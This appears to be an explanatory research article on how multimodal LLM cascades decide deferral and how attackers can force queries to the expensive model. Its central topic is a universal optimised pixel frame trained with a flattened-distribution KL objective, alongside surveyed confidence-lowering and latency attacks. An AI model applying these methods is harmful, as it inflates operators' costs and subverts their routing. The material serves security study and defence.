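# Attacks that push queries to the expensive model in multimodal cascades

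## How a multimodal cascade decides when to use the expensive model

A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. Large models of this kind are expensive to run. *Pro-Router* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons: a single image expands into hundreds or thousands of tokens (the small units in which a language model processes its input and output), and every token of the reply requires a pass through tens of billions of parameters. Many queries do not need such a model, so a cascade first runs a cheaper one, called the weak model, on every query. It computes a confidence score from the weak model's output and passes the query to the expensive model, called the strong model, only if the score is too low. Passing a query to the strong model is called deferral.

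The confidence score depends on the image and the question, and the person who supplies them may want a low score. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this dependence by adding a frame of optimised pixels around the image, which makes the cascade defer to the expensive model.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose a user uploads a bar chart of yearly sales and asks which year was the best, with four options, A to D. The cascade gives the image and the question to the weak model. Liu and colleagues prompt it to put the option letter on the first line and a brief explanation on the second, so the reply might be "C", followed by "The 2021 bar is the tallest". A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it emits one. The cascade condenses those probabilities,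 or some other feature of the output, into a single score c. It then compares c with a threshold γ that the operator fixed before deployment:

- if c ≥ γ, return the weak model's answer;
- if c < γ, return the strong model's answer.

When the cascade defers, the strong model answers from scratch using the original image and question, and the user never sees the weak model's reply. The rule uses the score as a proxy for correctness and doesn't check whether "C" is correct. The cascade's accuracy and running cost therefore both depend on how well the score predicts correctness.

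Liu and colleagues run their cascades with three different scores. The simplest is the probability of the answer token, which is the first token because their prompt puts the option letter first. If the weak model gives C a probability of 0.58, A 0.27 and the rest of its vocabulary a total of 0.15, it answers C with a score of 0.58. *Efficient Omni-modal Large Language Model Inference via Per-Query Modality Selection* (2026) uses nearly the same score, the largest probability among the four option letters, to decide whether to accept the answer from a stage that uses less compute and processes fewer types of input.

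Inverse perplexity is calculated over the whole reply, including the explanation. Perplexity is a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, and its cube root is about 0.71. Because the score averages over all tokens, a fluent explanation can mask uncertainty about the answer. For example, a reply with an option letter at probability 0.5 and nineteen explanation tokens at 0.95 each still scores 0.92.

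The last of the three scores measures agreement among sampled answers. The weak model answers the same query five more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the cascade treats each reply as a set of words. For each pair of replies, it computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. If four replies read "C 2021 tallest bar" and one reads "B 2020 tallest bar", the fifth shares two of six different words with each of the others, so their similarity is 1/3. Liu and colleagues average over all 25 ordered pairs, including each reply paired with itself. Seventeen pairs contribute 1 and eight contribute 1/3, so the score is about 0.79. Because of the self-pairs, five replies with no word in common would still score 0.2. The score needs only text, so an operator can compute it even for a model that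 does not expose its probabilities.

### Setting the threshold

Liu and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each score because the scores are on different scales. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, the weak Gemma model in their study averaged 0.87 for the answer token, 0.86 for inverse perplexity and 0.55 for agreement on clean inputs.

The procedure itself is short. The operator decides what share of queries the strong model should get, runs the weak model on a sample of clean data, sorts the scores and cuts. Take ten clean queries with these scores:

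0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.91, 0.95, 0.98

For a calibrated deferral rate of 30%, the three queries with the lowest scores should go to the strong model, so any threshold above 0.52 and up to 0.63 works. With a threshold of 0.60, the bar chart question above, which scored 0.58, goes to the strong model.

Only the order of the scores matters here, so a score of 0.60 need not mean that the weak model is right 60% of the time. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of text cascades for grading schoolwork, uses this order by testing every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and keeping the cheapest one whose grading stays within 0.02 of the large model's on a standard agreement scale. The method fails when the small model's scores bunch together. If nearly every query scores 0.90, no threshold can select a sensible 30% to defer, so the cascade defers almost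 everything or almost nothing.

The 30% is also guaranteed only for the calibration sample. After deployment the threshold stays fixed, so the reroute rate, the share of queries that actually reach the strong model, depends on how many scores fall below it. If something lowered all ten example scores by 0.3, seven would fall below 0.60 instead of three, and the reroute rate would be 70%. Four of the seven queries meant for the weak model would go to the strong model, an upgrade rate of 57%.

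### What a cascade saves

Every query pays for the weak model, and the deferred ones pay for the strong model on top of that:

average cost per query = weak cost + deferral rate × strong cost

If the weak model costs 1 per query, the strong model costs 10, and the cascade defers 30% of queries, the average cost per query is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, compared with 10 for sending every query to the strong model. The saving disappears at a deferral rate of 90%, and above that rate it would be cheaper to drop the weak model.

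In *Perceive Once, Escalate on Demand*, Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2026) study a cascade that follows a robot's video stream. A vision model with 2 billion parameters answers at every step, and one with 8 billion takes over for the 10 to 40% of decisions with the lowest confidence. Their measurements show that the compute needed by the large model varies, because it has not processed the earlier video and must work through the whole history on each deferral. With 64 frames, this takes nine tenths of the compute. Zhou and colleagues instead translate the small model's stored internal representation of the video into a form the large model can use, which cuts the compute for a deferral at 64 frames to an eighth.

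The weak cost also depends on how the cascade scores replies. Agreement scoring needs five extra replies per query. If each costs as much as the first, the weak cost in the example rises from 1 to 6 and the average cost from 4 to 9, which leaves little saving. Processing the image once for all the samples would lower these costs somewhat. Gui and colleagues measured how long various scoring methods take. Methods that make the weak model check its own answer in further passes took from two seconds to nearly two minutes per request, while a small add-on that uses the token probabilities already computed took 2 to 3 milliseconds.

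*Intern-Decision* (2026) reports results on 111 hard test items. A 4-billion-parameter model alone got 82 right, a cascade that deferred 42 items to the strong model got 97, and the strong model alone got 99. The cascade would take an estimated 140 seconds, while the strong model took a measured 300 seconds on all 111. With average times, the cost equation predicts about 118 seconds for the cascade. The deferred items may take the strong model longer than average, which would explain the difference.

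### When confidence is a good guide

The deferral rule takes in the weak model and ignores the strong one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what this omission costs. They derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers. It defers a query when

P(strong model is right) − P(weak model is right) > price of the call,

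with the price in units of accuracy. Suppose the price is 0.1 and the weak model has a 40% chance of being right on each of two queries. On one of them the strong model has a 90% chance, so deferring gains 0.5 and is well worth it. On the other the strong model has a 45% chance, and the gain of 0.05 does not cover the price. A confidence threshold cannot tell these two queries apart.

Confidence does as well as the best rule when it ranks queries in the same order as the difference between the two models' error rates, as it does, for example, if the strong model has the same error rate on every query. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, confidence can fail when the strong model is a specialist that does well on some kinds of input and poorly on others, when noisy labels make some queries equally hard for both models, or when the data in use differ from the models' training data. An operator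 cannot apply the better rule directly, because finding out how the strong model does on a query means running it. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, avoid this by using a tiny extra model to predict the strong model's confidence from the question alone. Combined with a more detailed reading of the weak model's internal states, this cut deferrals by up to 42.5% in tests that covered only text questions with multiple-choice answers.

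Even a rule based only on the weak model needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zhou and colleagues report 0.93 on multiple-choice decisions from a robot benchmark, for a model they had fine-tuned on that benchmark. Gui and colleagues, who used one scoring model for 15 benchmarks, report averages of 0.81, 0.75 and 0.69 for three small models. Gui and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what a general-purpose service can expect.

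Asking the model to state its confidence in words works worse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs under 19 conditions, from clean to badly degraded, and the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all of them. The mean probability of the answer's tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.91 under strong glare, against 0.69 for stated confidence. Each condition had only 100 images, and the model made a single mistake on the clean ones, so the glare result, with 13 mistakes, deserves more weight than the headline figures for clean photographs. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) also finds, on brain scans, that stated confidence fails as a basis for deferral, and cites audits of medical models whose mean stated confidence on wrong answers was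 0.82 to 0.97.

Token probabilities can also fail to reveal errors. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its mean token probability dropped by only 0.057. A cascade would have kept most of those wrong answers instead of sending the queries to the expensive model. Among small text models, *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that right and wrong answers can have the same near-zero entropy (a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens), in which case a threshold can't separate them. The dark photographs are an example of the third problem on Jitkrittum and colleagues' list, data unlike the calibration data. Adversarial images are another example, but with these an attacker has chosen the difference deliberately.

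### Routers, hybrids and handovers in mid-answer

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. *INAR-VL* (Šabanović, Maliakel and Brandić, 2026) describes a router for image questions that arrive at a small device with a link to the cloud. It computes four image features (blur, exposure, compression artefacts and fine detail) and six text features, such as length and signs of multi-step reasoning, then predicts how well each of four models would do. It sends a query to the cloud only if the best local model's predicted quality is below a set threshold and the best cloud model's is more than 0.03 higher than the local model's. The decision takes 10 to 30 milliseconds. The router kept 36% of requests on the device and got 72.1% of answers right, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for the device alone and 74.4% for the cloud alone.

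A router runs one model per query, whereas a cascade sometimes runs two. With the earlier prices and 30% of queries going to the strong model, a router's average cost would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 instead of the cascade's 4, if the cost of running the router itself is negligible. But the router has to decide without seeing how the weak model handled the query, which is the best evidence about it. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, the baseline that used only the prompt was the least accurate. An attacker targets the input features when attacking a router, but has to change the weak model's output when attacking a cascade.

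Pro-Router, a hybrid system proposed by Gui and colleagues, makes routing decisions both before and after a small model answers. A simple statistical model first estimates difficulty from the prompt's words, its length and the number of images. The queries that look easiest go to small models near the user, and some of the hardest-looking ones go straight to a 72-billion-parameter model in the cloud. After a small model answers, a neural network with about 67,000 parameters processes four quantities for each token: its log probability, the highest probability of any candidate token, the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens and the token's position in the reply. The network turns the whole sequence into one confidence score, which the system compares with a calibrated threshold. For one of the small models, processing the tokens in sequence gave an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.69 for a version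 that used a summary of the same quantities.

The handover can also happen in the middle of an answer. In *MSAO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a small model on the device drafts tokens for a cloud model to verify. As soon as the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold, the device sends the unfinished work to the cloud, which continues from there. This is neither a router nor a cascade in the strict sense, but it relies on the same kind of signal as a cascade. An image that spreads out the small model's probabilities should therefore trigger it too, though nobody appears to have tested this.

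### A cascade in commercial use

The image systems above are research prototypes, but *Cortex AISQL* (2025) describes a commercial database system of the same name. The system, from the data company Snowflake, extends the query language SQL with functions that call language models. One function, AI_FILTER, keeps the rows of a table that meet a condition in plain English, such as "the customer was frustrated with the delivery". An 8-billion-parameter model processes every row and outputs the probability of "yes". The system drops rows with a very low probability, keeps rows with a very high one, and sends the rest to a 70-billion-parameter model. It uses two thresholds because the uncertain cases on a yes-or-no question lie in the middle of the scale. It learns both thresholds while it runs, from a sample of rows that the large model labels. Users can set a budget for the large model, and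 once it runs out, the system uses the small model's answer even for uncertain rows.

On six text datasets, the cascade cut the average running time from 976 to 336 seconds. The F1 score, which combines missed rows and false hits in one number, fell from 0.812 to 0.777, while the small model alone scored 0.659. AI_FILTER has been generally available since January 22, 2026, according to Snowflake's *AI_FILTER for filtering with natural language predicates (General availability)* (2026). Snowflake's documentation page *AI_FILTER* describes an optimisation that is on by default for qualifying queries and credits it to "adaptive routing". The design in the paper is a cascade in the sense used here, so a vendor's term for its system doesn't reliably show when the decision takes place.

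AI_FILTER accepts images as well as text, but the published tests used only text, and Snowflake does not guarantee the optimisation for every query. So there is good evidence that a commercial product waits for a first answer before deciding whether to use the expensive model, but no public measurement of it doing so on images. It is unclear how common such cascades are behind chat assistants and cloud services, whose internal routing is rarely public.

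### What an attacker may want

Liu and colleagues consider a user of the service who wants better answers at the operator's expense, and so tries to get the strong model to answer a question that the operator would leave to the weak one. The altered image must bring the score below the threshold, but the strong model must still be able to answer the question, or the attacker gains nothing. System accuracy, the accuracy of the answers that the whole cascade returns, therefore matters as much as reroute rate in judging such an attack.

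The other aim is cost inflation, where the attacker wants the operator to spend more money and does not care what answer comes back. An image that keeps both models from answering correctly would work, as long as it triggers a deferral. The attacker does not have to submit the query. In the Snowflake example, a stranger may write a product review that ends up in a table, and a Snowflake customer pays to have it filtered. The stranger never sees the answer but could still make the row more expensive to process.

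An operator wants to protect two properties. Routing integrity means that an adversary cannot change which model a query goes to. Answer integrity means that an adversary cannot make the cascade return a worse answer. Either can fail without the other. A user who forces the bar chart question up to the strong model breaks routing integrity, but the answer may well improve. Both fail if someone raises the score of a wrong answer so that the cascade keeps it instead of deferring to the strong model, which would have corrected it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to an image can do this without altering a character of the answer. An attacker can also break answer integrity alone, by tricking the weak model into giving a wrong answer with a high score on a query it would have kept anyway. The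 routing is then as the operator intended, and the cost is normal.

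## Why confidence can be lowered without changing the answer

An attacker who wants a deferral only has to lower the weak model's confidence score, not change its answer. The answer is the option that ranks first, while the score depends on how far it leads the others. If an altered image narrows that lead enough without reversing it, the weak model gives the same answer, but the cascade defers the query to the expensive model.

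### Ranking and gap

Before a model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw number for each option, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ...)

If a model gives three options logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing every logit by 3 gives 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and the probabilities become 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. The first option has the highest probability both times, but a cascade with a confidence threshold of 0.7 accepts the answer at 0.84 and defers to the expensive model at 0.53.

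Only the gaps between the logits matter. If the winner leads the other options by g₁, g₂ and so on, its probability is

p_top = 1 / (1 + exp(−g₁) + exp(−g₂) + ...)

Dividing by 3 shrinks the first option's leads over the other two from 2 and 3 to 0.67 and 1. The first option wins as long as both leads stay above zero, even if its probability is barely above one third. With four options, the winner's probability can fall almost to a quarter.

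Operators commonly use temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, to bring a model's confidence into line with its accuracy. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined a cascade of two image classifiers whose weak model divides its logits by about 2.13. The scaling cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 14.8 to 2.3 percentage points and left every top label unchanged. An attacker who controls only the image cannot divide the logits directly and has to find pixels that shrink the gaps between them. Liu and colleagues' forced deferral attack aims for this kind of flattened distribution.

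Forcing a deferral should also take a smaller change to the image than changing the answer. Suppose the score is the probability of the weak model's top answer, and an attacker alters an image gradually until that answer switches from C to A. At the switch, C and A are equally probable, so neither can exceed 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the cascade would therefore have deferred the query before the answer changed. The same reasoning applies to any threshold above 0.5, but it doesn't determine how large a change a given image needs.

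### Attacks on confidence estimates

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents a working attack on image classifiers that changes their confidence but not their predicted labels. For each image, the attack computes how every pixel affects confidence in the predicted label. It then shifts all pixels slightly to lower confidence if the prediction is right, or to raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, the attack halves the shift and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it leaves the image unaltered, so accuracy cannot change.

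Galil and El-Yaniv's attack changes the order of a classifier's confidence scores without changing its accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ResNet50 stayed at 76.01% accuracy, but the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible confidence cut-off, rose from 7% to 44%. A score unrelated to correctness would give 24%, the model's overall error rate, so the attacked score was worse than a random one. The attack moved each pixel by little more than one of 255 brightness steps. It used ten substitute models to compute the shifts and needed only predicted labels from the target. When the attack had full access to another classifier, EfficientNet, nearly all of that model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

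Galil and El-Yaniv's attack lowers the confidence score of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, so it needs to know which answer is right, a weakness they acknowledge. An attacker who wants queries deferred to the expensive model doesn't need to know this, because they want to lower the score whether or not the weak model is right. Raising the score of wrong answers helps an attacker who wants the cascade to keep those answers instead of deferring.

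Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked models that use other confidence scores, including SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide which predictions to reject. In one version, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the ordinary softmax probability instead. An attacker may therefore not need to know which score an operator uses. Averaging several independently trained models made the score harder to attack, and larger groups were more resistant, but none was immune.

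In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) distinguish overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks. An overconfidence attack lowers a model's measured uncertainty, which they class as a threat to integrity because people will rely on wrong predictions. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty until nobody downstream can use the output, which they class as a threat to availability. In one of their examples, a doctor who checks uncertain tumour scans by hand gets a lot of unnecessary work. In a cascade, that work goes to the strong model. The underconfidence attack looks for a change δ to the input x that maximises the uncertainty U(x + δ) while keeping δ within a size limit, with no condition on the predicted label. Ledda and colleagues only formulated this attack, and their experiments cover the overconfidence attack.

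Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, did implement an underconfidence attack, and theirs must preserve the label. If k is the label predicted for the original image, the attack minimises

p_k − (largest probability of any other label)

and throws away any step after which k is no longer on top. In the three-option example this difference is 0.73 before the division by 3 and 0.26 after it. The attack continues until the difference is below 0.01 or it runs out of steps. Obadinma and colleagues ran it on two common types of image classifier, both with access to the model's internals and with queries alone, and confidence became badly misaligned with accuracy while the predictions stayed fixed. They deliberately left out downstream tasks, so the experiments establish that the score can collapse under a fixed answer but don't show how many queries a cascade would defer.

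### Early exits as a cascade inside one model

Experiments on multi-exit networks have measured how much extra computation an attacker can force by lowering confidence. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these networks as having extra classifiers attached to intermediate layers. The input passes through the layers in order, and computation stops at the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Each exit thus makes the same decision as a cascade, except that deferring means running more layers of the same network.

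Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, built an attack called DeepSloth to keep inputs from exiting early. They first tried ordinary adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause a wrong label. These ruined accuracy but rarely slowed the network. They often made it faster, because the network assigned high confidence to the wrong label and stopped. DeepSloth instead pushes the output of every exit towards a uniform distribution, in which all labels are equally likely. It changes the image in many small steps and never moves a pixel from its original value by more than 3% of the brightness range.

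To measure the damage, Hong and colleagues defined a network's efficacy, which is close to 1 if most inputs exit very early and 0 if all of them run to the end. For a network with 14 exits, tested on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, they report:

| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| Ordinary attack on the final output | 0.55 | 12% |
| Ordinary attack on all exits | 0.85 | 10% |
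| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, tilted towards the correct label | 0.02 | 81% |

DeepSloth removed 90 to 100% of the early-exit efficacy across the networks tested. The standard version also destroyed accuracy, probably because a uniform target favours no label, so small remaining differences decide which one ranks first. Tilting the target slightly towards the correct label brought accuracy back to 81% and still prevented nearly all early exits. This version is the clearest experimental case of a slowdown that leaves most answers unchanged, although it needs the correct label and was tested on only one network.

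In another experiment, Hong and colleagues split a network between a small device and the cloud. The device answered the images it could at the first exit and sent the rest to the cloud. The attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 5% to 96% for CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 99.97% for a harder dataset. The average delay on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker used one pattern for all images or lacked full access to the network. A single pattern lowered the 14-exit network's efficacy only from 0.77 to 0.62. Changes computed on a network of a different design lowered it to 0.63, and transfer in the opposite direction barely worked. Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on attacked images, gave partial protection but reduced accuracy.

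Researchers later applied the idea to multi-exit versions of BERT and related models, which classify text and don't write replies. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. An attack called SAME slowed four such models by a factor of up to five. A study called WAFFLE tested three exit mechanisms, with and without access to the model, and found trigger phrases that slow a model on any input. Another study traced the slowdown to confidence that fluctuates from layer to layer. It also found that ordinary misclassification attacks slowed the text models, whereas most of those Hong and colleagues tried on images had the opposite effect. Whether a wrong answer comes with high or low confidence seems to depend on the model and the attack.

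Monitoring accuracy is a poor defence against these attacks. Gu and colleagues point out in their survey that a latency attack may leave predictions unchanged, so an operator who watches only accuracy may miss it.

### Confidence stated in words

The argument about gaps does not apply when a model writes its confidence as a percentage next to its answer, because the percentage is generated text with no fixed mathematical link to the answer's probability. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests whether an attacker can still lower that percentage.

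The experiments used two text models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and 200 questions from each of three collections: medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. When asked for its confidence, the model either answered directly, reasoned first, rated each step of its reasoning, or gave several replies whose ratings were averaged. The attacks altered the questions with synonyms, typos, or swapped and deleted words, and kept the changes that lowered the confidence percentage the model stated.

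Average confidence fell by 5.8 points with synonyms and 7.6 with random substitutions, swaps and deletions. Confidence dropped on only 29% of questions with synonyms and 43% with random edits, by about 18 points on average. The answers often changed as well. Synonyms changed 22% of the originally correct answers and 35% of the incorrect ones, while random edits changed 42% and 74%.

Obadinma and Zhu also report a reduction in confidence of "up to 30%", which comes from a single setting. Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering the misconception questions, and the attack added words chosen by automated search to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Stated confidence fell by 29.5 points, and every answer that had been right changed. In the same setting, 20 random words about uncertainty changed 82% of the right answers but lowered confidence by only 1.3 points.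 The search therefore accounts for most of the fall in confidence, but almost any clutter in the prompt would have changed most of the right answers. Averaged over all settings, the optimised strings lowered confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 on GPT-3.5. A user who only sends questions cannot normally edit the system prompt.

The largest changes in confidence came on questions where the answer changed too. Variants of the attack aimed only at confidence suggested that confidence and the answer are not strongly linked, but the study does not show as clearly as the work on image classifiers that one can be lowered without changing the other. It covers only text questions and models from 2024 or earlier. Stated confidence is also a weak basis for deferral in a cascade, as Ferdous found on food photographs, and it resists attack partly because it responds so little to the input.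 When Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in their questions, average confidence changed by less than 15 points.

### From one network to two separate models

GateDrain, the attack by Gu and colleagues, is the closest of these to an attack on a multimodal cascade, though both models in the cascade it targets are image classifiers with a fixed list of labels. The weak model, which runs on the device, keeps an image if its top label leads the runner-up by more than a threshold. The attack lowers this lead in 40 small steps, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. It raised the share of images sent to the strong model from 46.3% to 99.9%, so at least 99.8% of the images the weak model would have kept went to the strong one.

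The attack isn't designed to preserve the weak model's label, and many labels changed. This doesn't hurt the attack in a cascade, because deferral discards the weak model's answer. A separate strong model starts again from the image, so it can recover the right answer unless the alteration misleads it too. In an early-exit network, the later layers continue from features that the attack has already disturbed. In GateDrain, the strong model got 905 of 999 clean images right and 823 of the altered ones, a fall from 90.6% to 82.4%. DeepSloth's standard version reduced the 14-exit network's accuracy to 13%. The data and models differ, so the size of the contrast means little, but the strong model evidently kept most of its answers correct because it doesn't rely on the weak model's features.

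An attack on a two-model cascade has to get past only one threshold, whereas DeepSloth had to suppress every exit of a multi-exit network. However, the worst case takes more compute in a cascade. A cascade that defers every query runs both models each time, while a multi-exit network under attack uses about as much compute as the full network.

For a model that writes text, the extent to which the ranking argument applies depends on the confidence score. It applies directly to the probability of the answer token. Agreement among sampled replies also depends on the gaps between options, even though it is measured without using probabilities. If the model samples its option letter from the original distribution of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, two samples match 73% of the time. Flattening the distribution lowers this to 40%, although the same option is still the most likely.

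Inverse perplexity is averaged over the whole reply, so it is harder to lower by attacking the answer alone. In the earlier example of a twenty-token reply, reducing the option letter's probability from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the score only from 0.92 to 0.90. To get below 0.7, the attacker also has to make the model less confident in the explanation's tokens, and any token that changes alters the text that follows. The classifier experiments don't indicate how hard this is.

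The limits on pixel changes in earlier attacks also don't fit the new setting well. They are meant to keep an alteration hard to see, but a user who uploads an image to get a better answer has no one to hide it from and can add something as conspicuous as a frame. The weak results for a single pattern shared by all images came from tests with these limits, so they don't rule out a reusable frame that works much better.

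## How the Forced Deferral Attack is built

The Forced Deferral Attack by Liu and colleagues puts the same frame of optimised pixels around every image and leaves the user's question unchanged. Because the frame is reused, nearly all the work happens before the first query.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker needs the weak model's logits to train the frame. The simplest way to get them is to run the model, which is possible if the operator uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Both weak models in the experiments, Gemma 4 E2B from Google DeepMind and Qwen3-VL-2B from Alibaba, are open-weight. The attacker also needs a collection of images with questions but, unlike in Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, doesn't need the correct answers.

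The attacker does not know which confidence score the cascade computes or what threshold the operator has set. The attacker trains only on their own copy of the weak model, so the operator sees no suspicious trial queries.

Liu and colleagues also allow for an attacker who lacks the exact weak model and trains the frame on another model from the same family. They didn't test this case, since every frame in their experiments was trained on the same weak model that the cascade used. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that image attacks on multimodal models often lose much of their effect on models the attacker could not inspect, and DeepSloth transferred poorly between image classifiers of different designs. An operator who uses a public model may also run a modified copy. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes official versions that store the weights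 at lower precision to save memory. A frame trained on the full-precision model may well work on such a close copy, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Three requirements

The attacker can't minimise the cascade's confidence score directly because the score is unknown. A frame optimised to shrink the gap between the two likeliest tokens might have little effect on a cascade that measures agreement among sampled replies, and the operator could switch scores at any time. Liu and colleagues therefore target the token distributions, which the cascade uses to compute its score or sample replies. When each distribution is concentrated on one token, the answer token has a high probability, the whole reply has a low perplexity and repeated samples agree. Flatter distributions should lower that probability, raise the perplexity and reduce the agreement. This reasoning doesn't cover scores based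 on confidence that the model states in words.

The unknown threshold also makes the task harder. The attacker can't tell when a score is low enough to stop, so the frame has to lower confidence by a wide margin.

The question must also remain answerable from the altered image, because the strong model receives that image too. Heavily blurring a chart, for example, might lower the weak model's confidence, but the strong model would have to read the same blurred chart.

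Finally, one trigger should work on all images. Training a new trigger for each image takes many passes through the weak model, which could easily use more compute than the better answer is worth. A universal trigger is trained only once, and attacking a new image then only requires shrinking the image and pasting the trigger around it as a frame.

### The training objective

Take the bar chart question from earlier, which the weak model answered with "C" and "The 2021 bar is the tallest". Training on this example goes as follows:

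1. The attacker gives the weak model the unframed chart and the question, and records its reply together with the logits at every token. The model always picks the likeliest token here, so the reply involves no randomness.
2. The attacker divides all the logits by a temperature T above 1 and applies the softmax function. This produces a flattened distribution for each position in the reply, which serves as the target.
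3. The attacker adds the current frame to the chart and runs the weak model again. At each position, the model receives the recorded tokens up to that point, whatever it would now have written itself, and computes a distribution for the next one.
4. The attacker measures how far these new distributions are from the targets, works out how each pixel of the frame affects the distance, and adjusts the frame to reduce it.

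The attacker repeats this over many images, with one frame for all of them. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the target at position t is

q_t = softmax(z_t / T), with T > 1,

and the frame is the solution of

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/|D|) Σ_D (1/L) Σ_t KL( q_t ‖ p_w(· | x̃(δ), x_Q, y_<t) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- δ is the set of pixel values in the frame, and δ* is the best set found.
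- D is the training collection of images and questions, and |D| is its size.
- L is the number of tokens in the recorded reply, and t runs from 1 to L.
- z_t is the vector of logits for position t on the clean image.
- x̃(δ) is the image with the frame around it, and x_Q is the unchanged question.
- y_<t is the part of the recorded reply before position t.
- p_w is the weak model's probability distribution for the next token.
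- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the earlier example with three options, division by 3 turned 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 into 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20. A frame with no effect leaves a divergence of 0.29 from this flattened target, and a frame that produces the target exactly brings it to 0. The divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to a token that has substantial probability in the target, so the training strongly discourages a frame that leaves the model confident.

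The formula uses the recorded reply as the reference, whether it is right or wrong, so it does not need the correct answer. It also does not use a confidence score or a threshold. At T = 1, the target would be the clean distribution, so the frame would be trained to leave the distribution unchanged.

Feeding the model its old reply is a standard technique called teacher forcing. Without it, a single changed token would alter the text that follows, and the attacker could no longer compare the two runs position by position. Averaging over L gives each explanation token the same weight as the answer token, so in a twenty-token reply the option letter contributes only a twentieth of the loss. This addresses the problem from the previous section that attacking the answer token alone barely changes the inverse perplexity of a long reply.

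Teacher forcing still leaves a gap between training and use. The first token of the reply has nothing before it, so the model predicts it under the same conditions in both. From the second token on, training covers only the case where the model repeats its old reply. If the framed chart makes the model write "A" and then explain why 2019 was the best year, training did not optimize the distributions along that path. The attack therefore has more direct control over the answer token's probability than over scores computed from whole replies.

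### Why the target is not uniform

The most direct way to make a model unsure is to maximise the entropy of its distributions. The entropy H(p) is highest when p equals the uniform distribution u over the vocabulary V. The two aims are equivalent because

KL(p ‖ u) = log |V| − H(p)

and the size of the vocabulary does not change. Liu and colleagues reject this target because it discards all information about which tokens the model found plausible on the clean image. In their view, this can pull the prediction away from the original reply and also harm the answer that the strong model gives later.

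Maximising entropy does not preserve the model's ranking of the three options. Suppose one frame produces the flattened target of 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, and another produces the same numbers in reverse, so that the option the model found least plausible now has the highest probability. Both distributions have the same entropy, so an attacker who maximises entropy has no reason to prefer either. The first has a divergence of 0 from the flattened target, and the second has a divergence of 0.34. A uniform distribution has a divergence of 0.09, so training towards the target also discourages a uniform output.

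Other attacks have used the uniform target, sometimes because it disrupts the model's answer, which is a drawback here. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) aims to make a model write as much as possible, because longer replies take more time and energy. One part of its loss pushes every token's distribution towards uniform, to move the model away from its original wording. Another part lowers the probability of the token that ends a reply. The resulting images made replies about eight times as long on average and led the model to describe things that were not in the picture. This suits an attacker who only wants to use up time and energy, but not one who wants a good answer.

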